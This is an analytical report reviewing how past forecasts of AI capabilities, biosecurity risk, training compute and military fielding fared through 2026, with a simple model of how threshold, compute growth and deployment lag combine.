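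Todd mostly forecast slower progress than occurred. In August 2025, Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd had often guessed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores could rise. Moving from 2% to 4% on such a test takes about as much progress as moving from 10% to 20%, so a model that scores 2% is only four doublings away from 32%.

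The largest miss was in mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a solution to such a problem, with a computer-checked proof, in September 2026.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) describes a forecast that looked wrong within two months. On 14 January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. METR's estimate alone was weak evidence, since its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra also looked at individual tasks.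 According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, METR had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

The revised forecast may never be scored properly, because METR's tasks are too short to measure a 100-hour horizon. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

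A more enthusiastic group did better. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly by the website AI Digest. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
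| OSWorld (using a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters were furthest off on hacking. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Even this group therefore underestimated the pace of change on two of the questions most closely related to weapons. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the tests about as well as those who expected them later, so a good record on tests does little to show whose long-range dates are right.

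### A capability that arrived while experts placed it after 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics, whether accidental or deliberate. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of one killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. That figure rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

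Most participants expected AI to match a group of top virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, months after the participants had answered. By the experts' own reasoning, the higher risk figure therefore applied almost at once.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) was completed on 5 December 2024 and published in January 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI shared early results from o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, wrote that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought this was out of reach. OpenAI may already have had this capability while the report was being written.

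### The forecast of training compute

The same report projected that, if trends continued, some models would use about 100 times as much training compute by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. If the baseline is GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a 100-fold increase would be a training run of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

The largest run with a published estimate, Grok 4, used only 25 times GPT-4's compute, but GPT-6 Astra probably came much closer to 100 times. On the rough assumptions used earlier for its 100,000 processors, a run would reach that level after about five months with 8-bit arithmetic, or nine and a half with 16-bit. Lee estimates that the largest data centre of December 2025 could have done such a run in under five months, so the hardware was available. The projection was therefore probably about right, though OpenAI would have to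 publish its figures to confirm it.

Even a correct compute forecast would have been a poor guide to capability. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic recently said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP. That figure includes post-training and is about five times GPT-4's compute. A commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models. Still, anyone who had assumed that leading capabilities would require a hundred times GPT-4's compute would have expected some of them too late.

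backslashN draws a worrying conclusion for arms control. Inspectors who watch only the largest computing clusters could miss a dangerous project if modest amounts of compute are enough.

### Forecasts that came too early

Forecasters overestimated AI's usefulness in at least one laboratory study. A nonprofit called Active Site had 153 novices attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result, as they describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with language models would complete the three main tasks, compared with 12% of those without. In fact, 5.2% of the people with language models completed them (about four people), compared with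 6.6% of those without (about five).

The trial used models from summer 2025, a few months after o3 had matched the virologists. The models' knowledge of how to fix an experiment was evidently not enough to get a beginner through eight weeks of laboratory work. With so few successes in either group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but the 15-point gain that forecasters expected looks unlikely. The virologists made the worst predictions, expecting 40% of the people with language models to succeed.

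Optimistic scenarios have also predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described how AI might reach superintelligence in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had come at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. The scenario was too slow on some points, however. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion, according to Todd.

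The team behind *AI 2027* has since moved back towards the scenario's timeline. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI is speeding up progress there 1.7-fold, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario.

Military forecasts are harder to score, because many concern secret programmes or have no firm deadline. However, the US Congress set dated goals in its defence authorisation act for 2001. A third of deep-strike aircraft were to be uncrewed by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The army came nowhere near the second goal. Congress may have set it high to push the armed forces along, so the miss is weaker evidence than a failed forecast would be. On a much smaller scale, ChatGPT reached the Pentagon's portal almost two months later than an OpenAI official had expected in June 2026.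 The 2022 forecasts about armed uncrewed ships are still unresolved.

These cases are too few to establish how far ahead of events military forecasts usually run. They do suggest that a planner should not make every forecast date earlier just because AI has beaten expectations on tests. The forecasts that were too late mostly concerned what a model can do at a computer, while the laboratory trial and the uncrewed vehicles also depended on people and equipment.

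### Combining threshold, growth and fielding lag

A rough calculation shows how much each uncertainty matters. If a capability needs k times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows g-fold a year, it arrives after

ln k / ln g years.

The table shows the results for three growth rates. The slowest is based on the assumption that training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's figure for new chips, and that algorithms stop improving. The middle rate adds an assumed threefold yearly gain from algorithms. The fastest combines that gain with the present fivefold yearly growth in training compute.

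| Effective compute needed (k) | Growth of 2.5× a year | Growth of 7.5× a year | Growth of 15× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× today's | 2.5 years | 1.1 years | 0.9 years |
| 100× | 5.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000× | 7.5 years | 3.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 10,000× | 10.1 years | 4.6 years | 3.4 years |

The fielding lag adds more time. For a software capability, such as a new method of cyber attack, a reasonable range is two weeks to eight months. A hostile user may need only an account, while the Pentagon took six to eight months to add new suppliers. For a capability that needs new sensors or vehicles, the range might be two to ten years. Across all these assumptions, the total ranges from under a year to about 20 years.

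To find the most important input, we can vary one at a time and hold the others at a middle value, with k at about 316 and g at about 6.1:

| Input | Range | Effect on a software capability's date | Effect on a physical capability's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed | 10× to 10,000× | 3.8 years | 3.8 years |
| Growth in effective compute | 2.5× to 15× a year | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |
| Fielding lag | 2 weeks to 8 months, or 2 to 10 years | 0.6 years | 8 years |

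If the three inputs are independent and every value in each input's range is equally likely (on a logarithmic scale for k and g), the fielding lag accounts for about 1% of the variance in the date for the software capability and 65% of the variance in the date for the physical one. The capability itself would have a median arrival time of 3.2 years, with an 80% chance of arriving in 1.6 to 5.9 years.

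Much of the effect of growth comes from the slowest case, in which algorithms stop improving. If growth is between 7.5-fold and 15-fold, it changes the date by only 0.7 years, while the amount of compute needed still changes it by 2.9 years. For software, a better estimate of that amount would therefore probably be more useful than a better forecast of chip supply.

Whether a capability needs only software or also new hardware depends on what a country has already built. A navy with suitable sensors in the water would need only new software to use them better, so its lag could fall from years to months. Adding the two delays assumes the navy waits for the AI before it starts building. If it builds in advance, the delays overlap.

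The lag for attackers can be shorter than the lag for defenders. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

### Why averaging forecasts does not remove every error

If 100 forecasters each miss by about four years, independently and in random directions, their average will typically miss by only about 0.4 years. If they also share a two-year bias, the average will miss by about two years, and adding more forecasters will not reduce that bias.

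People also tend to be overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and different that at most half could be right.

Forecasts that rely on the same doubtful milestone share its error. The AI Futures Project used METR's time horizons to forecast when coding would be automated. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it is unclear how long a time horizon automation would require, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate the trend in how much AI speeds up software engineers.

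The threshold could also be lower than it looks. Cotra notes that people usually divide a project of many months into shorter pieces. If AI agents could do the same, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any length. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a large project well is a long task that requires understanding the whole project.

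For some military capabilities, no amount of compute may be enough. For example, a quiet submarine might give off no signal that existing sensors can pick up. A 30% chance that no amount of compute is enough would move the median in the calculation above from 3.2 to 4.1 years, and there would be no date by which the capability was 90% likely to have arrived. Averaging only the dates that forecasters name leaves this possibility out.

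**Inputs that move together.** The calculation treats growth and fielding as independent, but a good new model can attract investment, speed up research and help armed forces install it. In the physical capability example, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.7 years for the capability's date and 2.3 years for the lag. The combined standard deviation is 2.9 years if the two are independent and 4.0 years if they are perfectly correlated. They could also offset each other if governments tested more powerful models for longer.

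Compute and algorithms are also linked, because many algorithms, like the transformer, help more in larger training runs. If slower growth in compute also cut the yearly gain from algorithms from threefold to twofold, total growth would be fivefold a year instead of 7.5-fold, and a thousandfold increase would take 4.3 years instead of 3.4. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the link to make little difference to whether AI research can speed itself up on fixed hardware, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and compute changes little in that time.

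The same links make it hard to interpret a surprising result. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers four explanations for Claude Mythos Preview's unusually strong performance in early 2026: chance, an unusually large training run, skills that carry over to longer tasks, and faster research with the help of AI. Todd thought the first two most plausible. A one-off increase in compute would bring some later progress forward, whereas faster research could keep shortening the time to every later milestone.

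**Secrecy.** Outsiders usually see a model only when its developer releases it. If the best internal model is six months ahead of the best public one, a forecast based on public models will predict capabilities about six months too late. A hidden change of pace causes larger errors. If progress is twice as fast as outsiders believe, a capability they expect in 1.7 years will arrive in about ten months, and one they expect in 3.4 years will arrive in 1.7.

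METR's assessment of Anthropic moved forecasts sharply in November 2026 because it drew on internal data. Even with that access, a lot remains unsettled, since METR reports that Anthropic's own researchers are also significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

When developers disclose too little for a direct estimate of training compute, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. This is reasonable for judging which models exceed a regulatory threshold, but the estimates cannot serve as independent evidence that more compute produces higher scores.

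Governments classify much of the remaining evidence. Bengio and colleagues say this makes it difficult to assess biological and chemical risks comprehensively. For military AI, secrecy can hide a system that already works, so public forecasts date its arrival too late. It can also hide delays and failures, so forecasters who see only a programme's announcement may expect the system too early.
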